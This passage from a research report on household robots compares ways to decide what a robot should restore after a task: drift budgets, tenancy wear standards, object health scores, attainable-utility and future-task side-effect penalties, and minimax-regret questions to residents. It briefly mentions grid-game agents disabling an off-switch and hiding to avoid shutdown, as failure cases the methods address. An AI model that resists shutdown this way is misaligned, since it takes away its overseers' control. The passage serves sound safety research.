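| Access | a chair leaves a gap of 84 cm, and a resident's wheelchair needs 80 cm | 4 cm into the gap |
| A child's reach | a knife is 40 cm from the front of the worktop, a child can reach 30 cm, and the margin is 5 cm | 5 cm towards the front |

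If one shift affects several boundaries, the smallest allowance applies. The household doesn't have to list these allowances, because each comes from a simple rule about where the object may be. For the mug, the rule is "on the table, at least 5 cm from the edge". It is as easy to understand as a relation, but it excludes a mug that is only just on the table.

Some placements allow very little error. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* describes a robot making coffee with a filter whose support ring has to rest on the rim of a cup. If one side slips below the rim, pushing the ring further down can wedge it or disturb the cup, so the robot has to lift the ring, line it up and try again. After a failure, the robot completed two filter-handling steps in 94% and 82% of trials with a learned correction method, compared with 14% and 8% when it simply retried.

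Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining Recovery*, also decide what to restore by the effects of an object's displacement. If something knocks objects out of place during a task, their system, CoRe, restores those that the instruction mentions, those close to anything the task involves and those in the way of the goal. For each of the others, it predicts how the robot would continue if the object stayed where it was. If the arm would move in nearly the same way, CoRe leaves the object alone. The method reduced the number of physical restorations by 42.2%. But CoRe checks only for effects on the robot's task, so it could leave a mug at the far edge of the table if the mug doesn't affect the arm's path. A household would also need to check whether a displaced object could cause a fall, block a door or endanger a child.

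### Fifty tasks, one metre

If the robot measures each shift from the start of the current task, small shifts can add up. Suppose a robot pushes an armchair 2 cm towards the balcony door every day while vacuuming, and the tolerance is 2 cm. Every task passes, but after 50 tasks the chair has moved a metre and may be blocking the door. Shifts in random directions would partly cancel out, leaving the chair about 2 × √50, or 14 cm, from where it began. But a robot that always starts from the same charger may well push the chair the same way each time. A benchmark that resets the room before every task can't reveal this problem.

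One remedy is to compare the home with a fixed reference, such as a scan from the day the robot arrived. The second push leaves the chair 4 cm from its place in the scan, so the robot has to put it back. However, if a resident moves the chair 60 cm closer to the window, the robot will move that back too, and will keep doing so until somebody updates the scan.

Another remedy is a cumulative budget, which counts only the robot's own shifts. The robot records where the chair is before and after each task and adds up the differences. If the budget is 10 cm and each push moves the chair 2 cm, the sixth push brings the total to 12 cm, and the robot has to move the chair back by that amount. If the resident moves the chair between tasks, that shift doesn't count toward the budget, but the robot should then reset its total to zero. If the resident moves it during a task, the robot may count that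 shift as its own.

Measurement errors also build up in a cumulative budget. If each recorded difference is typically wrong by 1 cm, and the errors are independent, the total after 50 tasks is typically wrong by about 7 cm, which is most of the budget. A fixed reference avoids this because each check compares one new measurement with the reference measurement.

A third option is to measure from the last place where a person left the object. If the chair is still where the robot left it, within measurement error, the robot keeps the old reference. Otherwise, the robot assumes that a resident moved the chair and uses the new place as its reference.

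| Measured from | The robot pushes the chair 2 cm a day | A resident moves the chair 60 cm between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Start of each task | the chair moves 1 m in 50 tasks | the robot leaves it there |
| Fixed reference | the robot corrects it after the second push | the robot moves it back |
| Budget of 10 cm | the robot corrects it after the sixth push | the robot leaves it there and resets the total |
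| Last place a person left it | the robot corrects it after the second push | the robot leaves it there |

The last rule seems best for most furniture, but a robot following it can mistake a push from the dog for a resident's choice, or miss a resident's small adjustment and later undo it. Hazards don't need any of these rules, because a limit such as "at least 5 cm from the edge" doesn't change over time or depend on who moved the mug.

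Moving an object back restores its position but does not undo the wear from moving it. If the robot pushes a chair 2 cm out and pulls it 2 cm back, the chair is in its old place, but its legs have scraped the floor twice.

### Wear, dirt and damage

The calculation with the cup and the dust showed that counting every gradual change can make a broken cup look like the better outcome. But ignoring all gradual change would excuse a robot that cut vegetables directly on the worktop and scratched it a little every day. Landlords and tenants face the same problem at the end of a tenancy. The usual standard distinguishes "fair wear and tear", which tenants don't have to pay for, from damage, which they may have to pay for.

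Britain's House of Lords defined fair wear and tear as reasonable use by the tenant plus "the ordinary operation of natural forces", according to *wear and tear is it fair*, a guide from the landlords' association NRLA. The guide concedes that this isn't the most useful definition for rented homes. *Fair wear and tear*, official guidance from Queensland's Residential Tenancies Authority, gives pairs of examples instead.

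| Fair wear and tear | Careless damage |
|---|---|
| furniture or ordinary footsteps flatten a carpet | somebody stains the carpet |
| an old, warped frame cracks a window pane | somebody slams the window and cracks the pane |
| plaster cracks as the building settles | somebody hammers in nails and chips the plaster |
| sunlight fades the paint | candle smoke discolours the paint |

The window pane is cracked in both cases, and only the cause differs. A restoration list that recorded only the state of the pane couldn't distinguish them, so the robot would also need a record of how hard it had shut the window. For cases without such a record, *Wear and tear in renting*, by the British deposit scheme mydeposits, offers the rule of thumb that wear happens over time, while damage is often sudden or avoidable.

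The standard also depends on the object and how people use it. Propertymark's *What is fair wear and tear?* lists several factors, including the item's age, quality, original condition and usual lifespan, its expected use, who lives in the home and the length of the tenancy. A household could treat the robot as one more occupant and set a rate of wear. A hall carpet that normally lasts ten years would ordinarily lose about a tenth of its life in a year. Losing a third in the robot's first year would suggest that its wheels are too rough or that it always takes the same route.

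RTA and NRLA both recommend photographs as evidence of a home's condition. Photographs of the floors, worktops and door frames taken before the robot's first task would give the household a fixed reference for wear. A fixed reference wouldn't cause the trouble here that it does with the armchair, because scratches, unlike furniture, stay in place.

The comparison with tenancy doesn't hold for dirt. An earlier version of RTA's *Fair wear and tear* says that dirt, grime and grease are not wear and tear. That is reasonable for tenants because they have usually made most of the dirt, but the same rule would require a robot to clean the whole house after even a small task. A robot should clean up what it spills, but removing dust that would have settled anyway is a separate chore.

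Tenancy rules settle who pays for damage, but not what a robot should do about it. A landlord may accept money for a stained carpet and leave the stain. Compensation is also a poor guide to what a household values. Propertymark says that landlords must not end up better off than before, so a grandparent's old, chipped bowl may justify little compensation even though it may be what the family least wants to lose.

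The most serious difference is that fair wear and tear is not a safety standard. A stair carpet worn by ordinary use can still trip somebody, and an unlatched gate can be dangerous even though it is neither worn nor damaged. The household should therefore check for hazards first and apply the tenancy standard only to changes that are safe.

### A health score for objects

Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give each object in a simulated home, and the robot itself, a health score. It starts at 100 and reaches 0 when the object is completely damaged. At every step, the simulator subtracts any damage from force, temperature or liquid. For force, the formula is

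damage = Λ × max(load − threshold, 0)

The load is a weighted sum of the contact forces on the object, and Λ controls how fast damage builds up above the threshold. A fragile object has a low threshold and a high Λ. Each object also has a range of temperatures it can tolerate. It loses health at every step its temperature is outside that range, and the loss is faster the further outside it is.

Damage accumulates during a run, so a robot can't avoid a penalty by spreading the harm over several smaller blows if each one exceeds the threshold. Loads below the threshold don't lower the score, however often they occur. The score can therefore reflect damage from slamming a drawer, but not wear from ordinary use. A drawer that a robot gently opened ten thousand times would still score 100, even if a real drawer's runners would have worn out.

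The accompanying benchmark, OopsieBench, has 32 tasks. Most have an easy solution that risks damage and a more careful one that avoids it. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a robot control model from Nvidia, on the benchmark. It opened a microwave door in 92% of trials, but did so without damage in only 4%. It turned on a stove in 88% of trials, but did so without damage in only 8%. The stove task ran in a simulator for which OopsieVerse has no thermal model, so the damage recorded there came from excessive force, not heat. RobIn Lab's *OopsieBench* page lists 13 tasks in the other simulator. All 13 cover mechanical damage, but only two cover heat.

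The score measures harm to objects, even where the simulator models heat. A burner plate built to withstand 300 °C would keep its full 100 points at that temperature, although it could badly burn a toddler.

In some of the experiments, a run counted as safe if every object's health stayed above 95. A robot trained on a mixture of careful and careless demonstrations wiped a worktop successfully every time, but only 35% of its runs were safe by this standard. A single health limit is less crude than a single distance limit, because each object can have its own damage threshold. But users have to set those thresholds by hand, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate real damage.

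Using health scores to filter training demonstrations made a real robot arm safer. One version learned from simulated demonstrations that people had recorded without seeing the scores, and another learned only from runs in which every object stayed at 95 or above. Each version made ten attempts at shelving a cereal box and ten at pouring water. Filtering reduced unsafe behaviour from 75% of trials to 15% and raised safe completions from 5% to 65%. Real objects have no health scores, so the researchers judged these trials by visible breakage, spills on sensitive objects or unsafe contact.

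## Choosing features by what people can still do afterwards

Health scores for objects don't reflect the danger of a hot burner, because the heat hasn't harmed the plate. The danger is that people can no longer do some things safely near it. A designer can instead choose features by starting from the household's future activities, such as making breakfast or letting the dog out, and treating two states of the home as the same if those activities would go equally well from either one.

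### When two states are equally good

Let V_r(s) be how well activity r is likely to go if it starts from state s. The examples here use a scale from 0 (impossible or disastrous) to 10 (as good as usual). Given a set R of activities and a small tolerance ε, the states s and s′ are equivalent if

|V_r(s) − V_r(s′)| ≤ ε for every r in R.

When ε is 0.5, the two states are equivalent if moving the pan from its hook to the draining board lowers "make breakfast" from 10 to 9.8 and affects nothing else. A loose latch matters if it lowers "the dog plays in the garden" from 10 to 3. Nobody has to exclude dust explicitly, because it doesn't matter unless R includes an activity it affects, such as a resident with asthma sleeping in the room.

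*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) uses a similar rule for a single task. It merges two states if the long-run value of each action differs by at most a small ε between them, and proves that an agent planning with the merged states still acts almost as well as possible. In Abel's experiments, a larger ε always left fewer states but reduced the agent's reward. If the task is cooking, though, this rule merges states that differ only in whether a gate is latched, so R has to cover more than the robot's own chore.

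The rule doesn't quite divide states into cells, because small differences can add up. If an activity scores 10, 9.6 and 9.2 in three states, the second state is equivalent to both the first and the third, but the first and third are not equivalent to each other. A robot that compared each evening only with the one before could let the activity get slightly worse every day, as with the armchair that moves 2 cm at a time. Comparing every evening with one fixed baseline avoids this.

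### Penalizing a robot for what it changes

The best-known method of this kind is attainable utility preservation. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the robot a set of extra goals besides its task. For each goal i, Q_i(s, a) is how well the robot could do if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares each action with doing nothing, written ∅:

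penalty(s, a) = Σ over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The robot divides this by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a caution setting λ and subtracts the result from its reward for the task. The designers don't need to know the right goals in advance. They hope a robot that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the one they should have given it. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves the vase.

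Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid games, with extra goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. They normally used 30 goals, but five were enough in the game where a crate can get stuck in a corner. The basic version failed a game in which the robot could disable its off-switch, because the comparison covered only the next step and the shutdown came later.

The penalty also counts gains in ability, because a robot that hides to avoid being switched off becomes better able to pursue its goals. A test of whether a home has been restored can usually count only losses, since a resident won't object if a task such as making breakfast has become easier.

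The same idea gives a distance between states. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as the average difference in value over randomly drawn goals:

d(s, s′) = E over R of |V_R(s) − V_R(s′)|

Here R is a random reward function with values from 0 to 1. If the robot can get from either state to the other in one step, the distance between them is less than 1. The distance between any two states is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if the discount factor γ is 0.99. An open drawer that the robot can shut in one push therefore scores below 1, while a change it can't undo may score much higher.

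### One random goal in SafeLife

In 2020 researchers extended the method from games with dozens of states to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many neighbours are alive. An agent can wreck a fragile pattern just by walking past it.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used a single extra goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network then learned to compress each view of the game into one number, and that number became the reward for the extra goal. The table compares the resulting agent with an ordinary learning agent.

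| Task | Side effects, as a share of the ordinary agent's | Reward for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more fragile cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

A simpler penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects in two of the tasks but also reduced the agent's reward. When new cells appeared at random, that agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically.

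Surprisingly, even one goal worked. Turner and colleagues suspected this was because wrecking a pattern makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve. But using four or eight goals gave worse results than they expected, and they couldn't explain why. The side-effect score also counted only damage to green cells, so the designers of SafeLife had already decided which feature mattered.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tried to make the method more practical by replacing the values Q_i with scores from any evaluator, such as a smaller AI model, and adjusting λ according to how often something goes wrong. They tested their version on software and text-based games rather than household robots.

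### Rewarding a robot for tasks it hasn't been given

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because somebody may want the robot to do something else in the same place later. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward:

extra reward = β × Σ over i of F(i) × V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and β is the importance of future tasks. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and V_i(s) is how reachable that state is from s. A robot that needs to break eggs for an omelette still has a reason not to set fire to the kitchen, because a fire rules out far more tasks than a broken egg does. The unreachability penalty would penalize both equally.

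This reward can make a robot interfere with people. Once a resident has eaten the pasta, no future task can use it, so the robot has a reason to take the plate away. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by comparing the robot with an imaginary one that does nothing during the current task. The real robot gets credit for a future task only if both robots could complete it, and the amount depends on how long the slower one would take. The real robot therefore gets no credit for saving pasta that the resident would have eaten anyway.

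The imaginary robot does nothing from the start of the task, rather than from the latest step. Unlike the stepwise baseline, this baseline gives a robot that has opened the front door a reason to close it.

In grid games, this version left the sushi on its belt and avoided every side effect when the program could calculate the reward exactly. The exact calculation ran out of memory in a game with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version averaged about one side effect per game there, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

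*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) describes a similar situation as a game between a person and an assistant, in which the assistant has to act before the person reveals the true objective. A household robot is often in this position, such as when it tidies up on Monday without knowing what anyone will want to do on Tuesday.

### Random goals still care about dust

Both methods still require someone to choose what matters. Turner proves that if the random goals assign rewards to individual states, the distance between two states is zero only when they are identical. If those states record where dust lies, some goals will give more reward for dust in one place than in another, so moving the dust makes the distance nonzero.

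The cup and dust example, used earlier to test relative reachability (the penalty for making states harder to reach), has 20 states, and neither the dust nor a broken cup can be restored. Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, and a patient robot goes to the best state it can still reach and stays there. If it can reach n states, the best reward averages n/(n + 1). At the start it can reach all 20, so the average is 20/21, or about 0.95.

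| Robot | Ends with | Average loss, goals over all 20 states | Average loss, goals about the cup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | cup whole, dust in the floor (2 states in reach) | 0.29 | 0 |
| Careless | cup broken, dust barely moved (9 states in reach) | 0.05 | 0.17 |

If the goals cover every state, breaking the cup looks much better than disturbing the dust. Choosing only goals that involve the cup corrects the order, but somebody still has to decide that the cup matters and the dust doesn't, now by choosing activities instead of features.

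Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the next goal, which causes the same problem. They say their method replaces the complex problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining future tasks, and they suggest learning from people which tasks are likely. Defining future tasks probably is simpler for a household, because residents can say that they will make breakfast tomorrow, but few could list every physical change that might spoil it.

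### Whose abilities count

The grid-game methods mostly measure what the robot itself can do later. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the flaw in this with a tall robot that puts something on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but a shorter person can't.

They define three kinds of plan. A *fact-preserving* plan changes as few facts as possible beyond those the goal requires. A *policy-preserving* plan interferes as little as possible with how other people or robots would reach their goals. A *goal-preserving* plan blocks as few of those goals as possible, even if people have to reach them differently.

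For goals, the planner starts with a set H of pairs (G, i), where agent i could reach goal G before the robot acted. Its score for a plan is

Σ over (G, i) in H of w(G, i) × [1 if i can no longer reach G, otherwise 0]

and a goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. The weight w can be the probability that agent i will want G next, or the importance of keeping that option open. The score for policies has the same form, with "using the usual policy" added to the test.

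A short resident might boil an egg every morning and look for the pan on its hook, then on the draining board, and nowhere else.

| Where the robot leaves the pan | Facts changed | Does her routine still work? | Can she still boil an egg? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining board | 2 | yes | yes |
| Low cupboard | 2 | no | yes |
| High shelf | 2 | no | no |

Counting facts doesn't distinguish between the three places. Preserving goals rules out the shelf, and preserving policies also rules out the cupboard. If a goal becomes impossible, every policy for reaching it fails, but a policy can fail while its goal remains possible.

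The earlier example of a truck leaking oil comes from the same line of research. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it blocks all three goals that the animals might have. If it can clean three patches of oil, it can leave two goals within reach, though the raccoon has to take a different route to the fountain. That plan blocks one goal but interferes with two policies.

Klassen and colleagues compared the planners on 12 problems. In the truck problem, the fact-preserving plan cut unwanted changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three goals, while the goal-preserving plan blocked only one. In one floor-painting problem, the fact-preserving plan cut the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable, so a plan that changes less can leave people worse off. In another floor-painting problem and three versions of a storage problem, the fact-preserving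 plans reduced the number of blocked goals to zero. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the problem.

Planning took about half a second when the software ignored side effects, and between 14 and 97 seconds when it preserved goals. Irrelevant objects slowed planning further. Preparing and solving the goal-preserving version of one storage problem took about 17 seconds, but about 102 seconds with two extra copies of every object. A real kitchen is full of irrelevant objects, so a robot would need to leave most of them out of the plan.

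The method also accounts for only the next goal someone pursues and assumes that nobody else acts while the robot works. Protecting the goals in H can even make other goals harder to reach. If H contains the resident's breakfast but not the toddler's playtime, the robot might leave a heavy pan within the toddler's reach.

Not every ability deserves protection. An unlatched gate makes it easier for a burglar to enter the garden and for the dog to wander into traffic. The household has to leave the burglar out of R, and include the dog's safe play in the garden but not its access to the street.

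### Considerate agents

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, apply the idea to agents that learn from rewards. Their agent receives its usual reward multiplied by α₁, plus a share of what others can expect to achieve after it finishes:

extra reward = γ × α₂ × Σ over V of P(V) × V(s)

Each V represents a possible set of interests and abilities, and P(V) is its probability. The "caring coefficient" α₂ sets how much the agent cares about the others.

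In one experiment, two agents share the only key to a factory, and each action takes a point off the score of the agent that performs it. If the first agent maximizes only its own score, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other can't finish and scores −123. With α₂ just above 0.011, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the other's to −33. With α₂ above 1, it lets the other go first, but their combined score stays the same. The household equivalent would be putting the scissors back, which takes the robot a few seconds and may save somebody a long search.

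Alamdari and colleagues also compare ways to combine several people's interests. In one example, an agent has to leave a doll somewhere for the others to find. If it maximizes the average benefit, it puts the doll near most of them. If it maximizes the benefit to whoever would be worst off, it puts the doll where the furthest agent doesn't have to go as far. The rule closest to restoration gives no credit for improvements and penalizes any harm. Under that rule, the agent leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one agent.

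The paper's simplified setting, in which the robot finishes before anyone else acts, suits a household whose residents are out. Two problems remain: a robot that expects a penalty when it finishes may put off finishing, and people may rate outcomes on very different scales. If one resident rates every inconvenience as a disaster, a robot that adds up the ratings will work mainly for that resident.

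### A spoon in another drawer

If a robot puts a clean, undamaged wooden spoon in a different drawer, somebody who knows where it is can cook as easily as before. The owner doesn't know, so making soup becomes harder. With ten drawers and no clue, the owner opens the usual one first and then, on average, has to open five more to find the spoon.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines its title term as unintended changes to what people know or believe. It extends the considerate agent by making the value depend on what the person has seen as well as on the state of the home. In a simulated kitchen, a robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks, and chooses where to put them. The table shows the extra effort for the person who comes in afterwards.

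| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| The robot's shortest route knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| An open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 8 | 8 | 0 |

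The ordinary robot put everything in the nearer cupboard. The second robot chose the cupboard that would save steps for somebody who already knew where things were. Only the third robot put both sets back where the person expected them, and it lost four points by doing so.

The floor was equally wet whether the wet-floor sign was standing or had fallen, but without the sign the person believed the floor was dry. In the last case, the robot caused harm by revealing something true. The person saw the food but not that it had expired, ate it, and became ill.

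The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand, so these tests don't show that a robot could infer it in a real home. The method also ignores a false belief unless it makes an activity go worse. But some epistemic side effects are easy to repair. If the robot tells the owner which drawer the spoon is in, the owner can make soup almost as well as before, and the spoon can stay there.

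### The toddler and the average

A hot burner lowers the score for "the toddler plays in the kitchen" from 10 to 4. If the list has two other activities that the burner doesn't affect, such as reading upstairs and doing the laundry, the average loss is (6 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2. If it has 99 other unaffected activities, the average loss is 6/100 = 0.06. A household with a limit of 0.5 would then accept the hot burner, even though the toddler is in just as much danger. Using the worst loss instead of the average gives 6 for both lists.

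Attainable utility distance averages over activities, while the definition of equivalence at the start of this section requires every activity to stay within ε, so it depends on the worst case. Both give wrong results for some changes, as these invented examples from a home with 100 listed activities show.

| Change | Effect | Average loss | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burner left hot | toddler's play loses 6 | 0.06 | 6 |
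| Spoon in another drawer | 20 kinds of cooking lose 0.5 each | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Half-finished jigsaw put back in its box | "finish the jigsaw" loses 9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| Water turned off | 60 activities lose 5 each | 3.00 | 5 |

The average ranks the spoon and the jigsaw above the burner. The worst case ranks the jigsaw above everything, including a house with no water, because it ignores how many activities suffer. Adding activities that the burner doesn't affect makes the average less sensitive to the burner. Under the worst case, each added activity is another chance for a false alarm, because almost any change will ruin something on a long enough list.

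Weighting each activity by how often it happens fixes the dilution. If the toddler plays in the kitchen every other evening, the expected loss per evening is 0.5 × 6 = 3, however many other activities are on the list. Splitting the toddler's play into "with blocks" and "with saucepans" doesn't change the total, because the same evenings are divided between the two.

Weighting losses by frequency understates the harm from rare emergencies. A chair that blocks the way out in a fire may reduce "escape from a fire" from 10 to 0, but if fires happen on one evening in 10,000, the expected loss is only 0.001. A household could therefore set a strict limit, such as a loss of 1 point, for any activity in which somebody might get hurt, however rare it is, and use expected losses for everything else. The hot burner and the blocked exit would both exceed that limit. The spoon and the jigsaw would count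 toward the weighted total, and the household can decide how much total inconvenience to accept.

Activities also need a time. Because the burner cools, it may spoil the toddler's play in the next half hour but not tomorrow morning.

### Is the list of activities any shorter?

The main objection is that the list of activities is as open-ended as the list of features. If R contains only cooking, laundry and reading, a hot burner adds no penalty and the method misses the hazard, just as a feature list without the burner's temperature would. The household can't solve this by using random goals, because the method would then penalize changes in the dust again.

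One activity can cover many features. A toddler can't play safely in the kitchen if a burner is hot, a knife is within reach, there is broken glass on the floor, or a bottle of bleach is open under the sink. A designer who included this activity with only the burner in mind would still catch the other hazards. People also know their own routines better than they know the hazards in their homes, and a diary kept for a couple of weeks would probably cover most of what a household does.

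Software can suggest activities that a diary misses, such as visits from grandparents. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, uses a language model to generate situations from a description of a person, the household, the home and the person's health. The prompt covers activities from cooking to help with moving around. Given a similar prompt, a model could list what a resident with poor balance might do in the next week. The household would still have to remove suggestions that don't fit.

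The reply works only if whoever estimates V_r knows how the activity can go wrong. A robot that doesn't know hot metal burns skin will score the toddler's play at 10 whether the plate is hot or cold. Adding the toddler to the list doesn't help that robot, although an adult reading the list would see the problem.

A household still needs a list of features, because a robot can't measure how well tomorrow's activities will go. Activities are most useful for finding and ranking those features. For each activity, a resident or a language model can list what would spoil it and add a feature for each problem that a robot could plausibly cause. "The dog plays in the garden" adds the latch to the list, and "the toddler plays in the kitchen" adds the temperature of the plate, both of which a robot can measure.

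## Finding out what a particular household wants restored

Two households with the same activities can want different things put back. Both may cook every evening, but one keeps its scissors in the left drawer and the other hangs them by the window. A robot can learn such details by asking the residents, inferring them from the state of the home, keeping records of habits and rules, or having a language model draft a list.

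| Source | An entry it could supply | An entry it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking residents | the pale rug must stay clean | a loose latch, if nobody thinks to ask about latches |
| The state of the home | the vase in the busy hallway must stay whole | the vase on a shelf that nobody passes |
| Habits and records | the scissors go in the left drawer | a rule that changed yesterday |
| A model's draft | the fridge should be shut | the chipped bowl that belonged to a grandparent |

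### Choosing what to ask

Asking the resident is the most direct method, but a resident asked about every object in the house would soon give up. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how a robot can pick a few good questions. The robot may change *free* features, such as its own position, but must never change *locked* ones. It treats every *unknown* feature as locked until the user gives permission to change it.

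In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, which the robot would dirty. The other routes all go through a closed door, d2. Two of them also require pushing aside a box, b1 or b2, which might hold something fragile, and the slowest goes around the boxes. The building also has a third box, b3, and another closed door, d3.

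The robot works out which features are relevant by finding its best plan under different sets of answers the user might give. If the user allows everything, the robot crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. If the carpet is off limits, the best plan moves b1 and opens d2, so those two are relevant. If b1 is also off limits, b2 becomes relevant too. No set of answers would lead the robot to disturb b3 or d3, so it never asks about them.

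Suppose the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about k features. It can't know in advance which questions will pay off, so Zhang and colleagues have it limit how much it could lose by asking the wrong ones. Let C be the features that the user would really allow it to change, and let u(Q, C) be the value of its best safe plan after asking about the set Q. The maximum regret of Q is

MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

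where Q′ is any other set of k features. The robot asks about the set with the smallest maximum regret.

For example, suppose the robot is fetching the basil and has a slow route that changes no feature it is unsure about. It could save five minutes by crossing a pale rug, three by moving a pram, or seven by opening the conservatory door and moving a plant pot behind it, but it can take only one of these shortcuts.

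| The robot asks about | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| the rug | the rug is off limits, but the pram isn't | 3 minutes |
| the pram | the pram is off limits, but the rug isn't | 5 minutes |
| the rug and the pram | both are off limits, but the door and pot aren't | 7 minutes |
| the door and the pot | the door is off limits, but the rug isn't | 5 minutes |

If the robot can ask about only one feature, it should choose the rug. If it can ask about two, it should choose the door and the pot instead. A method that kept the best single question and added another would never find that pair, because it would always keep the rug.

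Zhang and colleagues ran 1,500 trials on a small grid with ten randomly placed carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. Their algorithm always found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. A greedy method did nearly as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but fell behind as the number grew. When the robot could ask about almost all of them, even random questions worked. The simulated robot knew exactly what each action would do, and the user always answered correctly, so the trials don't show how well the method works when the robot mispredicts an action's effect or a distracted resident gives a wrong answer.

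The paper also considers *revertible* features, which the robot may change if it changes them back by the end. This is close to the restore rule. When the robot can ask two questions, the greedy method has it ask whether d2 is locked and whether it would have to close the door again. The minimax-regret method has it ask about d2 and the carpet, because closing a door takes only one step and permission to leave it open is worth very little. A household robot could apply the same reasoning to drawers and cupboards. If it can put something back in a few seconds, it should do so without asking.

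### Twelve uncertain features, three questions

The 2018 method assumes the robot already has a safe plan and is searching for a better one. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that has no safe plan yet. The robot asks the user one question at a time and stops as soon as it has found a plan the user allows or proved that none exists.

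Suppose a robot has to water the plants on a balcony and is unsure about 12 features of the flat. Three of them are the balcony door (which keeps the cat in), a clothes rack and a pale rug. The robot has two candidate plans: open the door and move the rack, or open the door and cross the rug. No answer about the other nine features, such as a half-finished jigsaw, could change what the robot does, so only the first three are worth asking about. The robot then has to consider eight combinations of answers instead of 4,096.

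The order of the questions matters too. Suppose the resident would allow the robot to open the door with probability 0.5, and to move the rack or cross the rug with probability 0.6 each. If the robot starts with the rack because a yes is more likely, it needs 2.24 questions on average. If it starts with the door, it needs only 1.7, because a no rules out both plans at once. Zhang and colleagues choose the next question with a score:

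score = p × (share of blocking sets that include the feature) + (1 − p) × (share of plans that change it)

Here p is the probability of permission, and a *blocking set* is a set of refusals that rules out every plan, with none to spare. In this case the blocking sets are {door} and {rack, rug}. The door scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 2/2 = 0.75, while the rack and the rug each score 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.5. (The probabilities and scores come from an example in the paper with four unknown features, of which three are relevant.)

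The score can put questions in a poor order when refusals are likely. If the probabilities are 0.9 for the door and 0.1 for the others, it still puts the door first, which takes 2.71 questions on average. Asking about the rack and then the rug would take 2.09, because the resident will probably refuse both, and then no more questions are needed. A slower scoring rule in the same paper gets this case right. In simulations with 10 to 14 carpets, both rules needed nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. With 14 carpets, that strategy took about 41 seconds to compute each question.

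The robot can sensibly ignore the jigsaw only when choosing questions. A robot that never plans to touch the jigsaw may still bump the table, so the jigsaw could belong on the restoration list even though the robot didn't ask about it. Both methods also assume that an answer about one feature reveals nothing about another, but a resident who protects a pale rug probably wants the pale sofa kept clean too.

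A more serious limitation is that the robot can ask only about features in its description. Newer work on learning from demonstrations addresses part of this problem. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), demonstrations may teach some aspects of a task poorly, so the robot explains in plain language which preferences it has inferred and a person can correct them. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) directs questions at the features that the demonstrations left unclear, but still assumes a set of candidate features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) says it is often unrealistic to settle on the features before a robot arrives, and lets users add missing ones by correcting the robot in words. For example, a user who says "You left the latch loose" could add a feature that questions about closed(gate) would never have revealed.

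### Inferring preferences from the state of the home

Residents put a lot of effort into arranging their home, so a robot can treat the arrangement as evidence of what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, assume that people have shaped the environment to suit themselves by the time a robot arrives. If an unbroken vase stands in the middle of a room they often cross, they have probably been walking round it.

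The method imagines a person, Alice, who has been acting in the home for T steps. For each possible set of preferences θ, it works out how likely Alice would have been to leave the home in its present state s_0, adding up every history that could have led there. It then chooses the preferences that best explain the state:

θ* = argmax over θ of P(s_0 | θ)

How much a robot can learn from an intact vase depends on where the vase stands. As a simplified example, suppose a vase in a busy hallway has a 95% chance of surviving a year if the residents care about it and a 20% chance if they don't. A robot that starts out 50% sure that they care should be 83% sure after seeing the vase intact at the end of the year. For a vase on a high shelf, the chances of survival might be 99.5% and 99%, so seeing it intact would leave the robot at about 50%.

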